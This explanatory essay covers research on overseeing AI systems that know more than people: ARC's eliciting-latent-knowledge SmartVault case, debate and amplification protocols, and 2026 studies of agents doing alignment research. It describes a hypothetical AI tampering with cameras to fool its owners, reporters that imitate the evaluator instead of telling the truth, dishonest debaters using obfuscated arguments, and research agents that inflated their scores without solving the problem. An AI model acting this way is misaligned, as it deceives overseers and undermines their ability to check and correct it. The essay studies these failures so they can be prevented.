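# Using AI assistants to improve human understanding for AI oversight, and what the assistants cost to train

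## The problem of overseeing a system that knows more than its overseers

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it does and correcting it when it does something its developers do not want. Most methods of oversight rely on human judgement. People rate the system's outputs, and developers train the system to produce more outputs like those rated well. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones, and it becomes less reliable as the system learns things its overseers do not know. One response is to give the overseers AI assistants that help them understand or research a subject, so that human knowledge keeps up. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, published an argument that this response could fail. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues that assistants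 able to pass on everything a strong system had learned might take far more computation to train than the system itself. The argument depends on a test case about a diamond in a vault and on a strict limit on how much computation a safety method may use.

### How training works and what it costs

A modern AI system is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network an example and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. In a procedure called gradient descent, the program uses calculus to find how a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process on further examples an enormous number of times. Developers choose the examples and the loss, but not what the network learns as the loss falls. If two quite different internal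 procedures would score equally well on the examples, the loss provides no basis for choosing between them.

Training compute is the total arithmetic that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, documentation from a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the usual way to count it. Running one example through the network takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find the changes takes about twice as many again, which makes six in all:

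training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

For a language model, an "example" is a token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters that goes once through 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest training run in its records, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a safety method doubled the compute of such a run, the developer would have to pay for about another 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

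### When a bad outcome looks good

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, had described the weakness of human ratings earlier in 2021, in *My research methodology*. His example is a system that watches the world through cameras and uses a learned model to predict what they will show after any given action. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for plans whose videos would rate highly. If the predictive model understands the world better than the raters do, some plans may gain influence over the cameras through steps that the model represents clearly but no rater would notice. Such a plan can produce more attractive footage than any real future could, so a search for the most attractive footage will select it. This requires no ill will, because the search optimises ratings and the ratings depend on footage.

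ARC's report gives a simple, concrete example of this worry. The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond from thieves. Its many sensors and actuators (moving parts that a controller can operate) combine in ways too complicated for the owners to manage, so an AI system runs them. The owners watch the room through a camera.

The core of the system is the predictor, which takes in the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People can follow a few of these action sequences from start to finish, but most are far too intricate, so people can judge them only by the predicted footage. A plan rates well if the footage shows the diamond on its pedestal. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera rates just as well.

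The owners could install more cameras and point them at one another. Christiano and colleagues thought this was sensible but did not want to depend on it. It might stop working once the system's plans become sophisticated enough, and the owners would have to keep adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from their own security system. Sending a person into the vault has the same problem. The person is effectively one more sensor, and a strong enough system, perhaps working with others, could incapacitate the person and write the report itself.

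If the predictor correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, something in its calculation must reflect the tampering. In this limited sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering, even though the footage doesn't show it. So ARC proposed adding a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal calculation and answers people's questions in ordinary language. An honest reporter would answer no when asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and the owners could reject the plan without learning how the trick worked. ARC called the task of training such a reporter "eliciting latent knowledge", where latent facts are those that the people asking cannot observe.

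### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to begin with easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault so clumsily that people can see everything that happens, including any tampering. People answer questions about these episodes, and developers train the reporter to give the same answers. The developers then hope it will still answer honestly when a stronger system makes plans that nobody can follow.

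Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter has learned. To discuss this, ARC needed a specific description of how the predictor works, so it assumed the predictor uses a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Given the observed values of some variables, the net yields probabilities for the rest.

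ARC modelled the human's picture of the world as a Bayes net too, so that it could describe an honest answer exactly, as a function from the machine's variables to the human's. A person might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. To translate, one finds the points where the diamond is and looks up which of the human's values they fall under.

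A reporter that works in this way is called the direct translator. It translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms and bases its answer on that. The report's other candidate, the human simulator, ignores nearly everything the predictor has worked out. It uses only the footage and the list of actions to calculate what a person looking at them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

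The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every training episode, because people understood those episodes correctly. Their loss is therefore identical, and gradient descent could produce either one. They differ only when a plan deceives the people watching, which is when the owners need an honest answer. The direct translator then reports that the diamond was stolen, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the labels contain any mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and so scores better than the translator.

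The same ambiguity arises outside the vault example. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) begins with language models that, when asked about breaking a mirror, answered that it brings seven years of bad luck. Developers can mark such answers wrong and true ones right. But correct marks fit the rule "tell the truth" and the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" equally well, and if the developers mark even one answer incorrectly, only the second rule fits all the marks.

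Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave this reasoning a mathematical form. In one example, a system learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the system may have learned to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, and the difference appears only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to catch. They proved that, for any evaluator whose mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, a system that performs optimally both in training and outside it will imitate the evaluator. They also proved that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor one equally capable system over another may still produce one that imitates the evaluator.

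The latter theorem shows that a risk exists but does not estimate its size. It also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour. The proofs assume that people and the machine describe the world with the same variables. ARC's SmartVault case does not make this assumption, so the proofs cover an easier situation.

### What a safe method may cost

ARC did not rely on the vault's owners refusing to use plans they do not understand, although doing so would avoid the problem. If searching through incomprehensible plans turns out to be very effective, there will be strong incentives to do it, and someone may go ahead despite the danger. A safety method therefore has to compete with the unsafe alternative.

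ARC called that alternative the unaligned benchmark, the model a developer would train if they ignored safety. In the SmartVault case, this is the predictor with its search procedure and no honest reporter. A safety method is competitive if the extra training compute it needs is only a small fraction of the benchmark's. Christiano and colleagues also wanted the finished system to run about as fast as the benchmark and do the original task about as well.

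The overhead of a safety method is *A*/*C*, where *C* is the number of operations needed to train the benchmark and *A* is the number the method adds. In *My research methodology*, Christiano contrasted a safe system that takes 1.01 times as much compute as the benchmark with one that takes 101 times as much, which are overheads of 0.01 and 100. A developer would hardly notice the first, but the second would make the safe version unaffordable for anyone already spending as much as they can. ARC added that the extra compute would ideally grow more slowly than the benchmark's, so that *A*/*C* shrinks as models get larger.

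### The builder and the breaker

ARC tested its ideas on paper, in a game between two roles that one researcher can play alone. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a world in which that training might go wrong, including how the predictor works there. The builder then says which reporter the training ought to produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder may then object that the breaker's world is incoherent or contradicts something known. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

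A breaker's counterexample sometimes fails. Christiano imagined a model that predicted the world by simulating low-level physics in detail, then noticed that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. He later found a more modest version that avoided this problem.

The breaker has to show that the model gave a plainly false answer to a question it understood and had the knowledge to answer correctly. The answer "The diamond is in the room" meets that test if the predictor's own forecast depends on a convincing fake. Borderline cases, such as a diamond whose atoms someone replaces one at a time over many years, do not count.

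In ARC's game, one plausible case is enough to reject a proposal, however unlikely it is. A counterexample therefore shows that a method can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would generalise honestly, but they rejected the method because they could not rule out the alternative. Their later claim about what assistants cost to train comes from the same game, so it has the same limit.

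They set such a harsh standard because things could change quickly. A method that works on systems of roughly human ability may break down soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and too little time to invent a replacement. They wanted methods that keep working however large the models become and whatever the models learn. They also expected the worst case to be easier to study in one respect, because thinking of one way a method could fail is much faster than measuring how it behaves in practice.

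The drawback is that this approach relies on simplified cases, and many readers object that no real network consists of one tidy Bayes net. ARC agreed, but replied that a real network probably does something like this some of the time, among much else, and that it would be odd for a method to succeed on a messy system and fail on a clean one. This reply is persuasive about what a finished solution must handle, but it does little to show that the hard cases will arise in systems people actually build. ARC was also unsure that its standard could be met, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

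### A person at the controls

Training on easy episodes fails because every label records what an observer concluded from the footage. The builder first tries to fix this by changing who writes the labels. A trusted person operates the actuators and tries to fool the people watching, then labels the outcome, knowing what the plan was for. If this operator hides the theft well, the observers believe that the diamond is safe, but the label records that it is gone.

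In ARC's illustration, the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around 9. An observer who suspects tampering happens to check 12, 90 and 17, finds nothing, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, which increases its loss. The direct translator answers correctly if the predictor has detected the tampering, so training favours it.

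The breaker responds with a better simulator, a reporter that reasons only with human concepts but far more thoroughly than any human. The operator's plan, however cunning, consists of ideas that people have, and an observer who heard it explained would understand it. The reporter checks all hundred weaknesses every time, so it catches number 9. Perfect reasoning would take an impossible amount of computation, but the reporter only needs to do the best it can. It will then miss the operator's trick only where the predictor has missed it too, and in those cases the direct translator is also wrong, so again no training example distinguishes the simulator from the direct translator.

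The direct translator and the thorough simulator give different answers when the stronger system takes over the vault. That system may know something that human understanding doesn't include. In ARC's example, it knows that transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, can be made to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to any engineer, through physical principles that no person understands. The system uses this effect to take control of the camera. The direct translator reports the tampering, because the predictor's forecast depends on it. The thorough simulator checks for every weakness known to people, finds none of them in use, and answers that the diamond is safe.

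A human operator cannot supply the missing training example. Anyone who triggered the transistor effect would almost certainly do so by accident and be as surprised by the result as the people watching. The operator would first have to understand the effect to use it on purpose and label the outcome correctly, so ARC next turned to AI assistants that could expand what people know.

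## How AI assistants would improve human understanding and the training labels built on it

People learn by reading, taking courses, weighing arguments and trying thought experiments, and researchers also make observations and propose and test hypotheses. Christiano and colleagues at ARC called this "doing science" and modelled it as a series of changes to the human Bayes net, each of which people understand when they make it. Ordinary science might be too slow to keep up with an AI system that learns very quickly, so ARC next proposed giving much of the work to AI assistants, which could do it faster and on a larger scale.

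### From an experiment to a training label

The proposal has five steps, each using what the previous one produced. The transistor effect, which no engineer knows about at the start, illustrates them.

The assistants begin with research. They start from what people know about computer chips, run experiments on memory chips, and find that certain harmless-looking conditions corrupt the stored data. They then report their measurements and an explanation.

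People then have to absorb the explanation. Understanding it changes an engineer's picture of the world. In Bayes net terms, the picture gains a variable for whether a chip is in the state that corrupts its memory, with an arrow from that variable towards what the camera shows.

A trusted operator who has this new understanding can trigger the effect on purpose. The operator works out a sequence of actions that puts the camera's chip into the corrupting state, so that the screen keeps showing the diamond, and then removes the diamond.

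At the labelling step, the operator receives footage of the episode, a list of actions and the question "Is the diamond in the room?" The diamond appears to be there in the footage, but the operator writes "no" because they know what the plan was for.

Finally, developers train the reporter on this label, and gradient descent adjusts it so that its answer moves towards "no".

This supplies the missing training example. The thorough simulator, which has only the concepts people had before, answers "yes", and its loss increases. The direct translator answers "no" if the predictor has learned about the effect and bases its forecast on it. Better reasoning would not correct the simulator's answer, because its model of the world lacks the concept it needs.

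ARC left most of the details open. The assistants would probably teach people while the predictor was still training, so that human and machine knowledge grew together. Christiano and colleagues also noted that the procedure might produce an AI trustworthy enough to run the vault instead of the operator.

### Right answers without understanding

An assistant can help a person reach the right verdict on one question without changing what the person understands. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a judge who has to decide whether a proof is correct. The proof is thousands of pages long and in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Two AI debaters argue about it until they disagree about only one inference, which concerns "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". The judge has no idea what these are, but both debaters accept the premises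 and the conclusion plainly follows from them, so the judge can name the winner despite having learned almost no mathematics.

A verdict of this kind meets only part of what ARC's strategy requires. If an assistant convinces the operator that an episode involved tampering, the operator can label it correctly. But someone has to create the episode first, and an operator who does not understand the transistor effect cannot design one or vary it to produce a hundred more. ARC expected the assistants to help at this stage, and the operator could carry out a plan they wrote. The reliability of the labels would then depend partly on what the assistants told the operator, and so on their honesty.

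### Training assistants to be honest

Developers would train the assistants by gradient descent too, so an assistant might learn to give explanations that people find convincing instead of ones that are true. ARC pointed to debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling as proposals for preventing this. All three repeatedly break a task into smaller ones until a person can judge the smallest directly.

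Suppose the question is whether a certain sequence of actions will freeze the camera's picture by corrupting its memory. Nobody can tell by looking at the sequence. But the answer is yes if the answers to three smaller questions are all yes, and a person can settle each of them:

- Do the actions put an unusual voltage on the memory chip? The circuit diagram shows this.
- Does this type of chip lose data at that voltage? A bench test shows this.
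- Would losing that data freeze the picture? A trial run of the camera's software shows this.

In debate, two copies of a model compete to convince a judge. Both receive the question and each states an answer, then they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then decides which of them said the most useful true things, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Suppose one debater, Alice, answers that the picture will stay live, and the other, Bob, answers that it will freeze. Bob points out that the fortieth action puts an unusual voltage on the chip. Alice agrees but says the chip can tolerate it. Bob refers to a bench test in which the same type of chip lost data at that voltage. The judge needs to look only at the test. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate.

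The method depends on it being "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues considered an empirical question. In their own small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. They had one debater argue for the correct digit and another for a wrong digit chosen in advance, each revealing pixels in turn. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This shows that competition can improve a weak judge's verdicts when the debaters cannot lie about the evidence, but it is weak evidence about debates conducted in words.

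In iterated amplification, the assistants cooperate instead of competing as they do in debate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person who answers hard questions with help from several copies of the model being trained. To answer the camera question, the person asks the copies the three smaller questions and combines their answers. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly. At first the copies answer at random, so the model learns only what the person can answer alone. Once it can handle simple subquestions, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learns to answer too. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

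If all goes well, the final model answers roughly as an enormous team of copies of the person would. The 2018 tests covered only five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The tests did not show whether people can split up real problems in this way.

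In ordinary reward modelling, developers train an agent using a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict human ratings. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a recursive version, in which each trained agent helps the user rate the next. In the camera case, developers would first train agents on narrow tasks, such as tracing voltages through a circuit or summarising bench tests. These agents would then help the user rate a more capable agent that writes full security reports. That agent could later help the user rate a still more capable one.

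In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, which is close to what ARC needs, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper. A helper agent checks whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reports them accurately. This works only if judging a paper is easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues assumed that judging is easier than producing for many tasks. The user must also remember to check everything that matters, because training may push anything the user doesn't check in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues did not know whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger mistakes by the next.

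None of these methods requires the person to end up understanding more. In a debate, the judge sees only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument. Amplification discards the subquestions after training, and the finished model may reach its answers in a completely different way. In recursive reward modelling, the user leaves more of the detail to machines as the tasks become harder. To serve ARC's purpose, the assistants would also have to teach the person. Developers could perhaps train them to teach in the same way, by having people judge their explanations, since Leike and colleagues expected explanations to be easier to evaluate than to produce.

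### Obfuscated arguments

Irving and colleagues supported debate with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. They replaced the human judge with a fast program that checks small steps, and they gave the debaters unlimited computing power. If both sides play as well as possible, debate then gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one debater's finished answer can handle the problems in NP, which have short proofs. Most researchers believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

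A short debate can settle a huge question, such as how many primes there are below a billion. Alice states a total. Bob disagrees, so she has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits it again. After about thirty rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

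Bob has to know in every round which half contains the lie. With unlimited computing power he always does, but a real debater may not. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics questions in front of human judges. Several weaknesses in the rules had been fixed, for example by letting debaters cross-examine each other about the meaning of earlier statements. A dishonest debater could still often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

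Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which.

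Barnes and Christiano also gave a general method for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, and a debater who doesn't know whether A is true cannot tell which. The dishonest debater can then split each assertion into two more in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, of which one is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

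Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step being right, so rejecting all arguments of this kind would not help. In two honest arguments from the physics debates, the debaters had made around thirty claims before laying out half of the argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to rule correctly on the individual claims.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with that power. The full argument must be short enough to write out, or robust enough to hold up despite a few errors. This excludes a lot of knowledge. An expert may be rightly confident in a conclusion because of long experience, yet unable to justify it step by step to a layperson. A model that had learned to predict chip failures from millions of examples could be in the same position. Amplification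 has an equivalent problem, because a person may unknowingly split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer.

### Debate with limited computing power

Later theoretical work has partly overcome this setback. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which the debater arguing for the right answer has the higher expected score, even with a fixed limit on computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explained that this requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works.

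Their own protocol keeps the advantage of looking at only a small part of the argument. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each and does not have to find a false one. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement shows how far off Bob was. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses points if she was wrong.

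Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number has no factors, and divides the range where its smallest factor could lie into ten parts. Bob knows that a factor exists but not where it is, so he gives each part a one-in-ten chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so she can't reliably find an error in Bob's estimates, and her obfuscated argument gains her almost nothing.

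An honest Alice also needs protection, because Bob could cast a little doubt on every subclaim of a sound argument. She can be sure of winning only if she can answer every subclaim that comes up and her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured stability with a number, ρ (rho). If each subclaim, taken by itself, is wrong with probability at most ε, then the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. In July 2026 they published a corrected version of their main theorem, after finding that their first definition of stability was faulty.

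One of their examples is the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. If two thirds of the studies are favourable, about a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed. That is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. An argument with a thousand steps that must all be right has a ρ of 1,000.

In a debate with *d* levels of subclaims, an honest Alice with a stable argument has an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). The theorem also says that for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and who limits her average score to at most

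(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. Alice therefore scores best by answering correctly. If she has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol may reject it. This makes the protocol less useful, but it does not let false claims through.

The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's computation grows with 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, not that training would find one. It constructs Bob using a procedure that consults the correct answers as it goes, which would take an exponential amount of computation in practice.

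*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the result for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Bob may either object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose a subclaim to pursue. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support her, when fewer than half do. She must then have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one at random from the papers she counts as favourable, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie. If she claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake would overturn her majority, and Bob wins by pointing this out.

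Over *d* levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, so roughly ρ^*d* debates are needed. With 99 papers at each of three levels and a ρ of 4, this is on the order of 64 debates, whereas exploring every branch would mean checking 970,299 claims. The guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using the judge's answers to questions but no information about how the judge reaches them.

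Bob saves work only when the evidence overlaps. When every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and Bob saves nothing compared with checking them all. This is true of the camera question above, but it needs only three checks. Assistants that had discovered a causal chain with thousands of links would need several independent lines of evidence for each part of it. For mathematics, where arguments often depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that debaters could supply proofs for a computer to check, and reserve debate for less exact claims.

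*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how many bits of a debate's transcript a judge must inspect, and finds that very few are enough even for complex tasks. This saves the judge's time, but someone still has to find the flaw.

In this theory the judge is a fixed source of answers, so the mathematics does not represent a person who learns from the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left systematic errors in human judgement as an open problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that oversight research should centre on learning. So far, that research has mostly been about which answers a judge can certify.

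### What ARC assumed

ARC's argument does not depend on solving any of these problems. Christiano and colleagues accepted that there might be no safe way to train such assistants, but assumed for the sake of argument that there was one. The assistants in their report do science and describe the results as honestly as their abilities, time and resources allow. Christiano had already looked for obstacles to debate and amplification, and had come to believe that the most serious difficulties would arise even if those methods worked.

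The remaining difficulty is a new version of the thorough simulator, a reporter that reasons from the improved human understanding. It accounts for the transistor effect and reports any plan that uses it. The operator can deliberately devise only plans that this understanding covers, so the reporter's answers match the labels as well as the direct translator's do. It fails when the vault's AI deceives the camera using something that the predictor has learned but the assistants never taught anyone. The assistants could prevent this failure by teaching people everything the predictor has learned, but ARC thought that assistants capable of this might take far more computation to train than the predictor itself.

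## AI agents that carry out alignment research

ARC assumed that assistants could do science, although in 2021 no AI system could run a research project by itself. Agents built on recent language models can now do much of this work, including designing alignment experiments, writing and running the code, and interpreting the results. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and a command line. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic published two studies of how well agents do this research and what an hour of their work costs.

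### Each generation helps to align the next

People proposed giving alignment research to AI systems before there were systems that could do it. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike meant an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research. People would align this first system and it would help them align the next, so they would not have to work out in advance how to align far more capable systems.

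OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team's goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which OpenAI could run in large numbers. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far and gave it four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he co-wrote the first of the two 2026 studies.

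*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form of the plan. Agents help build a safety case (an argument, backed by experiments, that a system is safe enough to use) for the next generation of agents. Each generation takes over more of the research. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand them the main responsibility. Bowkis and colleagues think this could end in catastrophe, partly because people may not notice the agents' errors.

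The generation-by-generation plan requires less of people than ARC's strategy. ARC wanted people to understand what the assistants discovered, whereas under this plan people have to check the research but may eventually stop learning from it.

Even checking is hard if nobody can tell good alignment research from bad. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded that people have "a real shot" at automating the work safely but could fail in many ways. He was most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. Agents could do a huge amount of this research first, and people could use the results to safely automate the more conceptual research, which might include arguments about how a system would behave in situations that nobody can safely test.

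The leading laboratories now write about the plan as something they may soon carry out. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that once its Claude models are better at alignment research than the best people, it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic acknowledged that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help, but added that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, following a fairly loose instruction. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour. These are the companies' own accounts of internal work, and published experiments are better evidence of what the agents can do.

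### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The first Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), addresses a problem that resembles ARC's. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and developers train a stronger model on those labels. The weak model stands in for human overseers, and the strong model for a system that has knowledge they lack. If the strong model only learns to imitate the weak one, it reproduces the weak model's mistakes, as ARC's human simulator reproduces those of humans. But the strong model may have learned the correct answers in its earlier training, and a good method would get it to give those answers.

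The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. In the main task, they read two chatbot replies and predicted which one people had preferred. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches when developers train it on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 65% has recovered 0.25 of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

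Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. They then started nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 in its own isolated computing environment, and gave each a different, loosely worded research direction. The agents chose their own ideas and experiments, posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code. They never saw the correct labels, but sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

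One of the agents' simpler methods, which reached 0.75, discards half of the training examples. For each example, it finds others that have similar internal representations in the student. If the teacher has labelled those neighbours differently, the example's label may be wrong, so the method is more likely to discard it. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. They also found that the agents did better when they were assigned different directions but given little other structure. Nine agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches and improved more slowly. In earlier development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps did worse than agents that planned their own work.

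The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 exaggerates the agents' advantage over people. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also worked more than twice as many hours as two people could in a week, even without sleep. They could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best result of a long search against a single test set. Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways the researchers had not foreseen. The researchers concluded that others should use entirely new data to test what such agents discover.

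Their own tests on new data gave mixed results. They took two of the agents' methods for predicting chat preferences and used them to judge solutions to maths and programming problems, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The better one worked on both. The other worked only on maths, because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker on programming.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset about the helpfulness of replies. They used the method that had scored 0.78, not the one that had scored 0.97. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the student's predictions before training, then trains the student on corrected labels and repeats the process. In production it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's predictions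 before training were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had elicited these predictions poorly, since they had tried only one simple way of doing so. But the agents also tended to find ideas that exploited features of the particular models and data they were working with.

The experiment also depended on known correct answers, which the owners of the SmartVault lack. The scoring server held these answers, so an agent could find out whether a method had made the student more truthful or only better at imitating its teacher. When a system knows things that no person knows, nobody can supply the correct answers. Wen and colleagues hoped that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, found on problems with known answers, would also work on problems without them. They thought that, for now, the main difficulty in alignment research was shifting from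 having and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can safely pursue.

### Ten known failures

In August 2026, three researchers, two of whom had worked on the April study, gave agents a wider range of problems. They first published the results as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and later changed the title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

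There were ten of these failures. They included stating things the model knows to be false (deception), giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy), complying with harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks) and making claims that a source does not support (hallucination). For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model with between about two and seven billion parameters and three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark they calculated how much of the room for improvement a method had used:

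fraction closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model scores 0.4 before training and 0.7 afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed across the benchmarks. Because this mean is a root of the fractions' product, a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero overall.

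Four agents first surveyed the published literature. Then five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searched the web, ranked a few ideas and wrote a short paper describing the best one. A monitoring model compared the paper with the agent's code and checked that the code followed the rules. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) to train the small model. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it to a shared forum.

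The agents could not train the small model to copy Claude or any other more capable model, and they could not use the benchmarks' data. Most of their methods taught the small model from its own outputs. For example, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained it on its own answers in which it had not given in. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

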